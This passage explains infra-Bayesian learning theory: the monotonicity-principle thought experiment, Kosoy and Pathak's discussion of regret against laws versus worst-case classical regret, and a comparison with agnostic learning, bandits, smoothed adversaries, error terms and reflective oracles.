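Matolcsi gives a more extreme case in *Infra Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*. He assumes that when identical copies of a person suffer in the same way, each further copy adds less to the total harm, which might, for example, grow with the square root of the number of copies. Suppose an agent is offered an ice cream for a child in return for creating and torturing a person. If the agent's hypotheses permit anything in the unobserved parts of the universe, the worst case already includes, say, a million copies of this torture, and one more raises the harm only from 1,000 to about 1,000.0005. The worst case includes no hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the offer.

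Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be simulated somewhere. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an extension of the theory in which the agent cares about which computations the universe runs, makes that assumption. The agents considered here don't face the problem in this form, because their loss depends only on their own actions and observations. But the example shows how an assumption about things the agent can't observe may change its choices about those it can.

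### Taking the worst case of classical regret

Pathak, who later wrote a paper with Kosoy, had expected credal sets to play a different part in the definition of regret. He proposed to place the credal set over environments and take the worst case of classical regret. For a set E of environments, the two definitions compare as follows:

- Pathak's proposal: max over μ in E of ( E[L_γ under μ^π] − min over π′ of E[L_γ under μ^π′] ).
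- Regret against a law: max over μ in E of E[L_γ under μ^π] − min over π′ of max over μ in E of E[L_γ under μ^π′].

Kosoy answered that the proposal doesn't address non-realizability at all, and Pathak agreed. If E contains only environments that the agent can list and compute, then the true environment is still outside E, and low regret on E guarantees nothing about regret in the true environment.

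Making E larger doesn't help. Let E contain every environment in which every second bit is 0, and suppose the agent loses 1 for each wrong guess. For any deterministic policy, some environment in E makes it wrong on all the other bits, while a policy designed for that environment gets them all right. Every policy therefore has a worst-case classical regret of at least about 1/2, even if the agent is very patient. Regret against the law compares the agent with a policy chosen knowing only that every second bit is 0, so an agent that guesses 0 at those positions has no regret.

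### Other responses to a misspecified class

Learning theory has several other ways to deal with a true environment that isn't on the list:

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws | The truth satisfies a law on the list | About the law's worst-case value or better |
| Agnostic learning | None about the environment | Nearly the result of the best strategy in a given class |
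| Adversarial bandits | Bounded rewards and a short list of arms | Nearly the result of the best single arm in hindsight |
| Error terms | The truth is close to an environment on the list | Nearly the best result, with an extra loss that grows with the distance |
| Reflective oracles | All the agents consult the same oracle | Each agent's hypotheses can include the others |

*Agnostic learning* can achieve more than laws when a short list of strategies includes a good one. For example, an agent might place one bet of fixed size on each run of the coin whose runs double in length. Its three strategies are to bet on the side that just came up, to bet on the other side, and not to bet. A learner that follows whichever strategy has done best so far soon settles on betting on the other side, and wins every bet from then on. An agent whose only true law permits every sequence is guaranteed no more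 than the 0 it gets by not betting.

This advantage is hard to keep in larger problems. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in supervised learning, where a learner predicts labels from examples, agnostic learning can be computationally intractable even when the realizable version is easy. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data, as with the terminal that rewards only a secret string. The guarantee for adversarial bandits is also useless when there are very many arms. Using laws as hypotheses avoids these problems by lowering the standard the learner has to meet.

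Work on *smoothed adversaries* still compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight, but it restricts nature so that no outcome is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a known reference distribution. If that distribution makes 1,000 outcomes equally likely and σ = 0.1, nature can't give any of them a probability above 1%. The permitted distributions form a credal set, and Kosoy and Pathak report that this restriction makes online learning as easy as ordinary statistical learning. However, the learner has to know the set beforehand, whereas in a robust bandit it learns the set. A predictor like Omega would also violate the restriction, because it can pick a single outcome with certainty.

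Error terms suit a class that is only slightly wrong. If one hypothesis gives every arm's expected reward to within ε, its best arm is at most 2ε worse than the actual best arm. With ε = 0.01, following this hypothesis for a million rounds loses at most 20,000 in expected reward, not counting any loss while the learner finds the hypothesis. The bound is useless for the coin with doubling runs, because any fixed probability of heads is off by at least 1/2 in either the runs of heads or the runs of tails.

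Laws have no such gradual error term, and the theorem guarantees nothing if a law is even slightly false. The law "every fourth bit is 0" is false if one in a thousand of those bits is 1, and the designer then needs a weaker law that permits the exceptions.

Reflective oracles address only the case where agents have to model each other. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. If H contains only "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", a good reply is to play whatever beats the opponent's last move. This strategy isn't in H, so if both players use it, each faces an opponent outside the class. Adding it to H creates a new learning problem, whose solution may again lie outside the class. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is still an open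 problem, despite recent progress with reflective oracles. With laws, Alice doesn't need such a class. Her law can leave Bob's strategy partly unspecified, but her guarantee is then only as good as the law's constraints on his strategy.
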